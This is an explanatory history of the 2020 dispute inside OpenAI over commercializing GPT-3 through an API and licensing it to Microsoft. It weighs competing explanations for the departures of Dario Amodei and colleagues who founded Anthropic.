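# The 2020 dispute over commercializing GPT-3 and the departures that founded Anthropic

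## OpenAI in 2020 and the people who left

Former OpenAI employees founded the artificial intelligence company Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had built GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI made public in May 2020 and began selling access to in June. Dario Amodei, who led the research behind the model, resigned that December. His sister Daniela Amodei and about ten colleagues left that winter to start the new company with him. Their reasons are still disputed. Participants and journalists have blamed the early sale of GPT-3, the low priority of safety research at OpenAI, distrust of its leaders, and a contest among executives over authority and credit.

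### From nonprofit to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

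In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use its influence for everyone's benefit, do the research needed to make AGI safe, and cooperate with other institutions. It worried that a race to build AGI would leave no time for precautions. If a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it.

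In a later argument over whether to sell a model, people who wanted to hold it back could quote the Charter's warning about a race, or its statement that safety concerns would probably reduce OpenAI's publishing. Their opponents could answer that the Charter also committed OpenAI to the cutting edge of AI and anticipated a need for substantial resources.

Computing costs soon upset the founders' budget. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it created a capped-profit company to raise the money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. (According to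 OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business has been a public benefit corporation since a reorganisation in October 2025.)

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told TechCrunch that the company had been talking to everyone involved about the new structure for more than a year. He was speaking for his employer, so this is weak evidence of what colleagues privately thought. Still, the future founders of Anthropic stayed for another 21 months, so the new structure is unlikely to have been the immediate cause of their leaving.

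OpenAI also said in March 2019 that it was working on new technology and "not commercial products". It repeated the point in July when it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, but it launched a product less than eleven months later.

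### GPT-2 and the habit of holding back

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. OpenAI announced its second such model, GPT-2, in February 2019 and declined to publish the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment.

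Three months later, in May, OpenAI began to publish larger versions step by step, a policy known as staged release. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sizes in parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. During those nine months the researchers watched online forums for signs of abuse. They found some people discussing misuse, but no code and no large-scale attempts. They warned that governments and other well-funded groups would be much harder to observe.

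Outside partners also tested the model. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave this small difference as a reason to publish the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had already said in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that staged release, together with sharing models among research partners, was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

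When GPT-3 arrived, OpenAI had a recent, well-documented example of delaying a model's release. People from both factions had been involved. Both Amodeis and Clark co-wrote the February 2019 announcement with Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI in 2020, and Brockman commented on a draft.

### GPT-3, the API and the bill for computing

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. How users could instruct the model mattered more to them than its size. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for every new task. With GPT-3, a person could type a request in ordinary language, add a few examples, and let the model continue the pattern. It could translate, answer questions, do three-digit arithmetic and write short news articles that readers had trouble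 telling from human ones. It remained weak at some tests of reading and inference, but a single model could now serve many customers without separate training for each, which made it much easier to sell.

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends text over the internet to OpenAI's servers, where GPT-3 processes it and sends text back. The customer pays for use and never holds a copy of the model. OpenAI opened the service on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for approved users, with rules against misuse (OpenAI, 2020). In September, OpenAI announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

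The GPT-2 precedent did not settle whether this was cautious. OpenAI could cut off an API customer at any time, whereas it could not take back a version of GPT-2 after publishing it. But OpenAI had waited nine months to publish the full GPT-2, and it offered outsiders its largest model within weeks of describing it. Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, had foreseen a public API for producing synthetic text at scale and called it "a substantial threat", because a simple interface can enable people without technical skill to do harm. They were apparently thinking of services that others might build without OpenAI's controls.

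OpenAI's need for money had become urgent because of scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size, its data and its computing power. As those three grow, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law, so each further cut in error by a given percentage requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. A laboratory that trusted the curve could therefore see how to build better models, but each step would multiply its costs. Brown and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, against tens for GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations a second.) They also found a bug in the filter meant to keep test questions out of the training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they left some tests out of the paper.

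### Who was who

Altman was chief executive. Brockman, a programmer from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer and chairman of the board. Sutskever was chief scientist. Mira Murati and Brockman led the launch of the API and signed its announcement.

Dario Amodei was vice president of research, though some summaries wrongly call him head of safety. In announcing his departure, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research jointly with Sutskever. The mistake may come from confusion with his sister Daniela, whose title several accounts give as vice president of safety and policy. It may also come from his interest in safety. An informal safety group around him gave priority to the risks of advanced AI, and some of its members were also making the models larger.

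Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reconstructed Dario and Daniela Amodei's careers in a 2026 article that To Vima republished. Dario joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016 and received the title of vice president in 2019 after asking for it. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and recruited her. She managed engineers, hired staff and for a time co-led the language project. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board in 2019.

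Clark handled policy and had submitted testimony to Congress on OpenAI's work (Clark, 2018). He led the GPT-3 paper's analysis of ethical impacts. Tom Brown, the paper's first author, helped build the training infrastructure and ran the main training experiments. Jared Kaplan also held a post at Johns Hopkins University. He and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and they used scaling laws to guide GPT-3's design.

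### The departures

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper |
| 11 June 2020 | OpenAI opens the API to approved users |
| 22 September 2020 | OpenAI announces the GPT-3 licence to Microsoft |
| December 2020 | Staff learn at a meeting that Dario Amodei is leaving |
| 29 December 2020 | OpenAI announces his departure and a larger role for Murati |
| January–February 2021 | More colleagues leave |
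| 28 May 2021 | Anthropic announces its first large funding round, of $124 million |

Amodei left about half a year after the API opened. The timing fits either a quarrel over the launch or older problems that led to a break only in December, and it doesn't favor one over the other. OpenAI's December notice was friendly. It reported that the people leaving said their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The same notice gave Murati responsibility for research, product and partnerships, to bring research, product and safety closer together. The two sides described different priorities, but neither mentioned a dispute over GPT-3.

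The new company did not rule out products either. When Anthropic (2021) announced its funding, Dario Amodei, by then its chief executive, said it aimed to build more capable and reliable systems and then deploy them. Research would come first "in the immediate term".

Eleven people appear by name in the early accounts of the move.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Place in Anthropic's founding |
|---|---|---|
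| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; led the GPT-3 research | Co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Co-founder |
| Jack Clark | Policy | Co-founder |
| Tom Brown | Engineering and training of GPT-3 | Co-founder |
| Jared Kaplan | Scaling laws | Co-founder |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws | Co-founder |
| Chris Olah | Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Co-founder |
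| Benjamin Mann | Training data and infrastructure for GPT-3 | Co-founder in some lists |
| Tom Henighan | Test tasks and software for GPT-3 | Early employee |
| Nicholas Joseph | Technical staff | Early employee |
| Amanda Askell | Policy; human evaluation of GPT-3 | Early employee |

Eight of the eleven co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, which had 31 authors, so their later objections were probably not to building the model.

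Published counts of the people who left range from seven to about thirteen, mostly because people have counted different things. The low figure refers to co-founders. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, mention seven former OpenAI leaders, and Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, shows all seven leaving in 2020. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* names the first seven people in the table. Contrary Research, an investment research publisher, adds Mann, for a total of eight.

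Higher figures include early staff. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts the Amodeis and at least nine others. Hagey and Jin, in To Vima, count "nearly a dozen other employees" besides the siblings, which would make about thirteen.

A contributor to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread that began in December 2020, found from LinkedIn profiles that Joseph had left in January 2021 and Askell in February. Counting only departures in 2020 would therefore leave both out. Others left OpenAI that winter without joining Anthropic, including Paul Christiano, who had led a team there working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Counting everyone who left would therefore overstate the size of the founding group.

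### Four explanations

According to the deployment explanation, people left because OpenAI released and sold GPT-3 too soon. A document from the first half of 2020 showing that one of them asked for a delay and was refused would strongly support this explanation. Evidence that they had approved the launch would count heavily against it.

In the broader safety-priority explanation, the dispute was about how much priority OpenAI gave safety research, and GPT-3 was at most an example. Evidence that managers repeatedly turned down requests for staff or computing power for safety work would support this explanation, while evidence that most of the company's safety researchers were content to stay under the same conditions would weaken it. The known evidence from that winter is mixed. Christiano left, but Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, joined OpenAI at about the same time to lead its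 alignment team.

The governance explanation is that people left because they distrusted how OpenAI made decisions and who made them. Complaints about broken promises or concealed decisions would fit this explanation well, particularly if they dated from before GPT-3 existed. The explanation would be wrong if the people who left would have stayed under the same executives in return for a later launch.

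The last explanation is that people left over power, credit and personal conflict. Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, cite such conflicts alongside safety as reasons for the split. Early fights over titles, publicity and control of projects would support this explanation, while departures by people with little to gain from those fights would count against it. Brown is hard to explain this way because he was listed first on the GPT-3 paper and hardly lacked recognition. He could still have followed Amodei out of loyalty, but then the explanation would depend on Amodei's motives.

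Governance and power are the hardest two motives to tell apart. Hagey and Jin write that Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board. Either distrust of Altman or a desire for more authority would explain that condition.

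## What OpenAI said publicly when it launched the API

Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the API announcement of 11 June 2020. None of Anthropic's future founders signed it, although both Amodeis and Clark had co-written the GPT-2 announcement sixteen months earlier. The people who run a product usually sign its launch announcement, so their absence is at most a faint sign of distance.

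When it launched the API, OpenAI published a list of questions and answers explaining why it was selling a product and why it was selling access instead of publishing the model. The answers don't mention the private objections that journalists later reported.

### The reasons for selling a product

OpenAI said it was launching the API partly to raise money, calling commercial products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". As recently as spring 2019, when an interviewer asked Altman how the company would earn revenue, he replied that "we have no idea", according to AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024). GPT-3 had since shown how expensive the next models would be. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million.

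That is a good reason to sell something eventually, but a weaker one to start in June. Microsoft had announced its $1 billion investment less than a year before, and OpenAI published no figures suggesting that it would soon run short of money. The trial was also free for two months, and prices took effect only on 1 October. An earlier launch probably did bring forward the first revenue, since free trials are a normal way to find paying customers, but OpenAI never argued that it needed the revenue by a particular date.

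The other reason was that OpenAI expected safe deployment to be "hard to get right" and wanted to see what went wrong when customers used the system. This reason fits an early launch better than the first, because nobody can observe real use without some real users. OpenAI later reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most. This supports the argument, though OpenAI was judging its own decision.

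But the need to learn doesn't determine how many users to admit, or when. VentureBeat reported that Koko, Replika, Casetext and several other companies had tried the API before the launch. OpenAI could have studied those pilots for another six months, much as it had relied on research partners for GPT-2. Opening the waiting list brought more users and more kinds of use, which gave OpenAI more to learn from but also meant that more could go wrong.

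Altman went further than the announcement in an interview with Fortune. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, quotes him doubting that OpenAI could succeed in its mission "without doing things like this along the way". He cited Walt Disney's line about making money in order to make more movies. If Altman meant this, products were a permanent part of the plan, and a few months' delay would not have settled the matter for a colleague who disliked selling models.

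### The reasons for an API

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the model for anyone to download. The first was again to raise money for research, safety and policy work. It is hard to charge for a model that anyone can copy, so this reason follows from the decision to sell and doesn't explain its timing.

OpenAI also argued that an API would help small businesses, which could not afford to run such large models themselves. VentureBeat reported that GPT-3 needed over 350 gigabytes of memory, which is what 175 billion parameters take up at two bytes each. No single graphics processor of the time could hold that much. But running the model costs little once someone has the machines. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text could use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. It therefore made sense for one owner to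 run the model and rent out access to it.

Brockman told Vanian that customers would need "no machine learning expertise". Solaiman and colleagues had worried about access that required no expertise, because cheap, easy access also helps abusers.

OpenAI's answer to that worry was its third reason, control. Because it could still change or withdraw access to its models, it felt "inherently safer to release them via an API and broaden access over time". This is a convincing reason to prefer an API to open-sourcing, the only alternative OpenAI discussed. But OpenAI did not explain why it launched in June rather than keeping GPT-3 in the laboratory until winter, or offering customers a smaller model first. Control is relevant to the date only in that launching early is less risky if a company can reverse a mistake.

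OpenAI also had a commercial reason to move quickly, which it did not mention. Jay Alammar, a machine learning instructor and investor, observed that its lead in the field gave it some room to charge what it liked until competitors arrived, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API*. A laboratory can instead use its lead to work on safety before others catch up. Selling early could shorten that lead by showing competitors that there is a market.

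### How access worked

Developers first joined a waiting list, The Next Web reported on launch day in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI chose whom to admit and gave each admitted developer a key, a code that identifies a customer's program to OpenAI's servers. The developer could then start experimenting.

The next step was a review of the finished application before it went live. The June announcement on OpenAI's website now describes this review as mandatory, but OpenAI revised the page on 18 September 2020. In the version online in July, OpenAI wrote only that it had individually vetted its users so far, was researching misuse, and would cut off harmful uses. It may already have been reviewing applications without saying so. Still, anyone inside or outside the company who judged the launch by its published terms in June saw looser controls than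 the page describes today.

Under the September rules, reviewers asked who would use an application, how risky it was and how its developer planned to deal with misuse. They were most wary of open-ended applications, which let people produce large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, for example, or by limiting its length and subject. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all colleagues. Launching without approval could cost a developer the key immediately. (The five-person threshold may be later than 2020.)

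As a last resort, OpenAI could cut off a customer. At launch it reserved this for harmful uses such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). In September it extended this to applications with too few safeguards against abuse by their users.

From October customers also had to pay. OpenAI charged by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word.

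| Plan | Price from 1 October 2020 | Tokens included | Each further 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | – |
| Create | $100 a month | 2 million | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 a month | 10 million | 6 cents |
| Scale | By arrangement | By arrangement | By arrangement |

Two million tokens come to roughly 3,000 pages, so a customer on the Build plan paid less than three cents a page. Hobbyists found this expensive. Tech Monitor (2020) spoke to Murat Ayfer, whose free website PhilosopherAI had answered 850,000 queries with GPT-3. He estimated that at the new prices his use so far would have cost close to $18,000. But three cents a page was far less than a propagandist would have had to pay human writers, so the price would have done little to deter the users OpenAI feared most.

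OpenAI told Tech Monitor in September that the API was still in a limited private beta and that it had no schedule for general availability. It had received tens of thousands of applications by then. The waiting list lasted until November 2021, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported, and OpenAI said its progress on safeguards had allowed it to end the list. The API's rollout resembled the staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI gradually increased the number of users rather than the size of the model.

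These controls gave OpenAI power over customers it knew about. It could turn away a developer who proposed a spam tool, insist on safeguards before an application reached the public, and stop an abusive account from generating more text. But it could not recall text that a customer had already copied elsewhere. A customer could also lie in the review, and users could find ways to abuse an honest customer's application. Nor could people read everything the model wrote. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, which OpenAI published nine months after the launch, put the average output at 4.5 billion words a day.

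The controls also could not slow down other laboratories, which could read the GPT-3 paper and watch the product sell. And they depended on OpenAI's judgment, since the company wrote the rules, decided who met them and collected the fees, and it announced no outside body with a say. Employees who trusted the leadership might have found that adequate, but those who did not would have had little reason to be reassured by the leadership's power to cut off access.

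### What the GPT-3 paper reported about misuse and bias

OpenAI had published its own evidence on GPT-3's dangers two weeks before the launch. Brown and colleagues tested whether people could tell the model's news articles from real ones. They had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com. About 80 people in the United States then read 25 articles, roughly half of them by human journalists, and rated how likely it was that a machine had written each one. Other groups of about the same size did the same with articles by smaller models in place of GPT-3's. For comparison, one group saw deliberately bad articles, which the researchers generated using a small model with extra randomness.

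Excluding "I don't know" answers, participants identified the deliberately bad articles correctly 86% of the time. Their accuracy was 52% for GPT-3's articles, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 54%, and guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy tended to fall as models grew, from 76% for the smallest model in the GPT-3 family to 55% for the second largest. The researchers repeated the test on two more groups of about 80 people, using articles of about 500 words based on 12 Reuters stories. Accuracy was 88% for the bad articles and again 52% for GPT-3's.

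The groups were small, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up, although factual errors are one of the best clues that a machine wrote an article. But the participants knew that some of the articles were fake, so ordinary readers, who aren't looking for fakes, would probably do no better. The experiment did not measure whether the articles persuaded anyone. Brown and colleagues called the result "a concerning milestone".

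Their assessment of the actual threat was calmer. They had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and since the first months after GPT-2's release they had found fewer experiments with language models and no successful use. Analysts they consulted saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The paper described the threat from less skilled abusers as "not immediate", partly because the models were unreliable. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, somebody still has to check its output, which limits how far the operation can grow.

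This assessment supports the launch, but Brown and colleagues also warned that abusers favor tools that are easy to use and run on stable infrastructure. The API offered both, though only to customers OpenAI had admitted. Brown and colleagues also expected that researchers would eventually build models consistent enough to attract more interest from malicious users.

The paper's findings on bias concerned faults GPT-3 already had. The researchers gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83% of them it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than one for a woman. To measure how strong this tendency was, they averaged the logarithm of the ratio of female-word to male-word probability across all occupations, so a score of zero would mean no bias. GPT-3 scored −1.11, and −2.14 when the researchers added "competent" before the occupation. If these are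 natural logarithms, male words were typically about three times as likely in the plain version and more than eight times as likely with "competent".

GPT-3 also used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. In five of the seven models tested, the words surrounding "Black" were less positive than those surrounding any other racial term. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes this work as preliminary and notes that the prompts had steered the models toward race. In the API announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the models were biased and described guidelines and tools it was still developing, a passage that someone arguing for a delay could have quoted.

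Some of the people who produced this evidence later left, including Clark and Askell. The early names at Anthropic do not include Girish Sastry, who ran the human evaluations with Askell; Ariel Herbert-Voss, who analysed the threat of malicious use; or Sandhini Agarwal, who studied bias. If fear of spam and propaganda had driven the departures, one might expect more of the specialists on those subjects to have joined the new company, and those who did to have written with more alarm. But the paper gives little evidence about other worries, because its discussion of harms covers only misuse, bias and energy use, not a race among laboratories or the risks of much more capable systems.

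While he was still vice president of research, Dario Amodei also discussed GPT-3 in a press statement on the paper by Brown and colleagues for the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference. He called fairness and misuse important concerns. He listed search and question-answering among the model's practical uses but did not mention the API. He also wrote that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling", which is surprising because the project he led had found the scaling trend largely continuing. The statement listed a public relations agency as its contact, and what he said on OpenAI's behalf may differ from what he thought.

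### The "exclusive" licence to Microsoft

In June Microsoft was not yet helping to sell the API, and Altman told Vanian that he hoped this would change. On 22 September Microsoft (2020) announced a different arrangement, in which it was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. OpenAI announced the deal the same day without using the word "exclusive" and stressed that the deal had "no impact on continued access" through the API.

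Both statements could be true because they referred to different kinds of access. API customers could only send text to GPT-3 and receive text back, whereas Microsoft would have access to the model itself. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI's Astonishing GPT-3 Model* quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that it could build the technology directly into its products. GeekWire likewise reported that other companies would keep the API, but only Microsoft would have the code and the underlying technical advances. "Exclusive" therefore meant that no other outside company would receive the code, though others could still use GPT-3 and sell products based on it.

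Much remained unclear. Microsoft did not disclose the price, and it did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked what else the exclusivity covered. Neither company announced how long it would last. (Court exhibits later revealed some of what Altman wrote about the licence in private.)

The licence fits poorly with one of OpenAI's June arguments for the API, that keeping control of the model was a safeguard. Under the licence, another company would have the code and could use it in its own products, and neither announcement mentioned OpenAI reviewing those products. The funding argument supported the licence as well as it had supported the API. An employee who had accepted the API because OpenAI kept control of the model had a new reason to object in September.

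However, anyone who objected to licensing on principle had known since July 2019 that OpenAI planned it, so the deal was not a complete surprise. It is unclear from the public record whether colleagues objected to the exclusivity, the terms or the way Altman had handled the deal.

### The farewell notice

OpenAI's notice of 29 December 2020 opened by praising GPT-3 and the API. Summarizing what the people leaving had told it, OpenAI predicted that Dario Amodei's new project would "probably" focus "less on product development and more on research". This describes their plans in general terms and gives no reason for leaving. A researcher who was simply tired of supporting customers could have described their plans the same way, as could someone who thought the API was dangerous.

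In the rest of the notice, Altman wished the founders well and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI also included what Amodei had told staff at a meeting earlier in December. He had thanked Altman, said he was proud of their work together, and said everyone in the field shared a duty to make things go well.

The notice included friendly words from both men, so the text was presumably acceptable to both sides, and both had practical reasons to keep it friendly. OpenAI had customers, a large investor and its remaining employees to reassure. The people leaving were about to raise money and recruit in a small field where they would keep meeting their former colleagues. A polite notice was likely under all four explanations, so it does little to help decide between them. Executives who part over authority and credit rarely announce it, so the lack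 of any mention of such a quarrel is almost no evidence against one.

The remark about products deserves a little more weight than the compliments. OpenAI had just launched its first product and did not need to mention that departing colleagues wanted to do less product work. That it did so makes it somewhat more likely that the company's commercial turn contributed to the departures. But the remark also suited everyone, because it made the split look like a difference in taste.

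OpenAI's reorganisation may be more informative than its choice of words. Murati, who had led the API launch, now had charge of research, products and safety. The company explained her larger role by her "strong leadership during our API rollout", and Altman called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of her new role. Murati described putting the models into products as a way to gain experience with safe deployment, which had been one of the arguments for the launch in June. People who wanted safety researchers to be able to hold a product back would probably have disliked the arrangement. But OpenAI announced it after Amodei had resigned, so it could have influenced him only if he knew of it beforehand. OpenAI may simply have needed someone to take over research after he left.

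## Reporting on the argument inside OpenAI over releasing GPT-3

OpenAI's public statements from 2020 mention no disagreement over the launch of the API. The fullest account of a disagreement is in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company by the journalist Karen Hao. She reports that Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to make GPT-3 as large as possible, as fast as possible, and then hold it back for a time. The company built the large model but was selling access to it by June 2020.

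### Hao's sources

Hao drew on about 300 interviews, many with people she does not name. Big Think reports that she interviewed more than 260 people, all employed by OpenAI or close to it. She had also interviewed Amodei in 2019, before the break, and quotes him by name from that conversation.

Altman and OpenAI declined to take part in the book. In a Mashable interview that CCStartup reposted, Hao said the company had promised for months to cooperate but never did. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had participated in only two of the forthcoming books and complained of people "so intent on twisting things". He didn't identify any specific error by Hao.

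One of the two books he endorsed was a biography by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, so it is the obvious book to check Hao's against. But the *Empire of AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes Hagey and Hao as relying on similar sources, so where they agree, they may have spoken to the same people. Hao has also had to correct her book, though the best-known error, a figure for a data centre's water use, is unrelated to what OpenAI did in 2020.

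Hagey's later reporting emphasizes a different issue. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* summarizes it as saying that the quarrel grew worse over who controlled the language-model projects. This doesn't contradict Hao, since people can fight over a project and its release at the same time, but it doesn't confirm that the release date mattered much.

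Better confirmation comes from Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the research community between 2019 and 2021, years before Hao's book came out, and gave them pseudonyms. "Cameron", who evidently still worked at OpenAI at the time, told him that worries about AGI had influenced how the company shared GPT-3, that it had delayed the paper, and that money had played a part in the API. Shevlane notes that the researchers who built GPT-3 wanted it to attract little attention, while the people turning it into a product needed customers to hear of it, but he does not describe two factions fighting over the launch.

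Hao criticizes both camps. In *Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of her book, she writes that those who fear AGI and those who want to hurry it along are "preaching from the same bible". She had little reason to flatter Anthropic's founders, and she portrays Amodei as pushing harder for scale than most of his colleagues, which is awkward for a company that advertises its caution. That makes this part of her account more believable. However, her unnamed sources for the quarrel may well have taken sides in it, and by the time they spoke to her, the two sides were running competing companies.

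### Scale fast, release later

According to Hao, Amodei came to large language models through safety research. In 2017 one of his teams was developing a way to train AI systems from human preferences. A person compares two short clips of a program's behavior and picks the better one, and the program learns from many such choices. The team used the method to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to apply it to a language model good enough that "we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", as he told Hao in 2019. OpenAI's first such model, GPT-1, was too weak, so his researchers worked with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger ones.

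After GPT-2, Amodei believed that enlarging language models might be the fastest path to AGI. But OpenAI had just declined to publish GPT-2 in full for fear of misuse, and a larger model would presumably be more dangerous. Hao writes that his solution was for OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible "but not immediately release it". Altman agreed. In *Gods and Demons*, she summarizes Amodei's general view as speeding up AI development while "throttling AI adoption".

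This follows from the idea of lead time, the period in which one laboratory is ahead of the others and could use the gap for safety work. If somebody will build a very large language model within a few years whatever OpenAI does, abstaining may mean that a less careful laboratory builds the first one. If OpenAI builds it first, its researchers can study the model, look for dangerous behavior and train it on human preferences until a rival catches up. No customers depend on the model in the meantime, so the researchers can change it or shelve it.

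The length of that period depends on what the rival does:

lead time = (date the rival starts + time the rival needs to build) − date OpenAI finishes

A bigger model takes a rival longer to build, because the rival has to find more money and chips and learn to run the chips together. Secrecy delays the rival's start. An API barely affects the building time, since customers never get the model itself, but it can lead a rival to start much sooner. A working product with a waiting list gives researchers elsewhere a very good argument when they ask their executives for millions of dollars to pursue an unproven idea. Amodei planned to gain time through both size and secrecy, and a public launch in June would sacrifice the time gained through secrecy.

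The part of the plan that relied on size worked fairly well. Shevlane found that others had made open copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months of its first release. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open equivalent, which he attributes to the computing hardware and engineering skill needed to copy it. But well-funded companies could build large models and keep them private, as DeepMind had done by then, so OpenAI's lead over its most serious rivals was shorter than two years.

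The plan also had a financial weakness. A laboratory that holds back its models goes without income that could pay for the next, more expensive one. OpenAI relied on Microsoft to cover the shortfall, and Microsoft might not have waited indefinitely for a return.

It is also unclear how long Amodei wanted OpenAI to wait. "Not immediately" could mean three months or three years, and Hao's summary of Amodei's position includes no test that the model had to pass first. A colleague could have agreed that OpenAI should wait and still thought June was late enough.

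Amodei has since given similar reasoning about one of Anthropic's own models. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he says the company held back an early Claude in 2022 because a release might "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said this years later, as the head of a competitor, but it suggests that Hao described his thinking correctly.

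### Ten thousand chips at once

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training AI models. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single language model. Hao reports that many colleagues found this absurd. At the time, a training run on a few dozen chips was large, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford felt lucky to have ten.

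Some arithmetic shows how big a step it was. Nvidia rated the V100 at up to about 125 trillion operations a second for this kind of work. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which 10,000 such chips could in theory get through in three days. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. At a quarter of it, the job would take about 12 days, while three dozen chips working at the same rate would need nearly nine years. (Brown and colleagues wrote that they had trained on part of a Microsoft cluster, so Amodei may not have got every chip at once.)

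Some researchers doubted that the idea would work. Others argued that growing the models gradually would be more measured, scientific and predictable. The scaling laws were a partial answer to the doubters, because they predicted that a much larger model would make fewer errors in guessing the next word. But researchers can't tell from a forecast of average error which abilities the model will have, such as writing software or convincing propaganda. By enlarging a model in smaller steps, they can examine each version before committing to the next. The drawback, for anyone who wants to keep a lead over rivals, is that each step takes months and gives those rivals another chance to notice the trend.

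Amodei won this argument with the help of the other leaders, who had their own reasons for supporting him. Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. None of those reasons required keeping the finished model secret, and Brockman's was, if anything, a reason to publicize it. So the leaders who had agreed on building GPT-3 were likely to disagree once the company had to decide what to do with it.

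### Objections to the June launch

Amodei's position leads most directly to the objection that a launch would alert competitors. By Cameron's account, people at OpenAI acted on this concern when they published the paper. The company held the paper back for some months as one of the things it "could do for AGI stuff". The researchers then tried to make it "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing. OpenAI published no blog post about it, and the researchers announced it themselves on Twitter.

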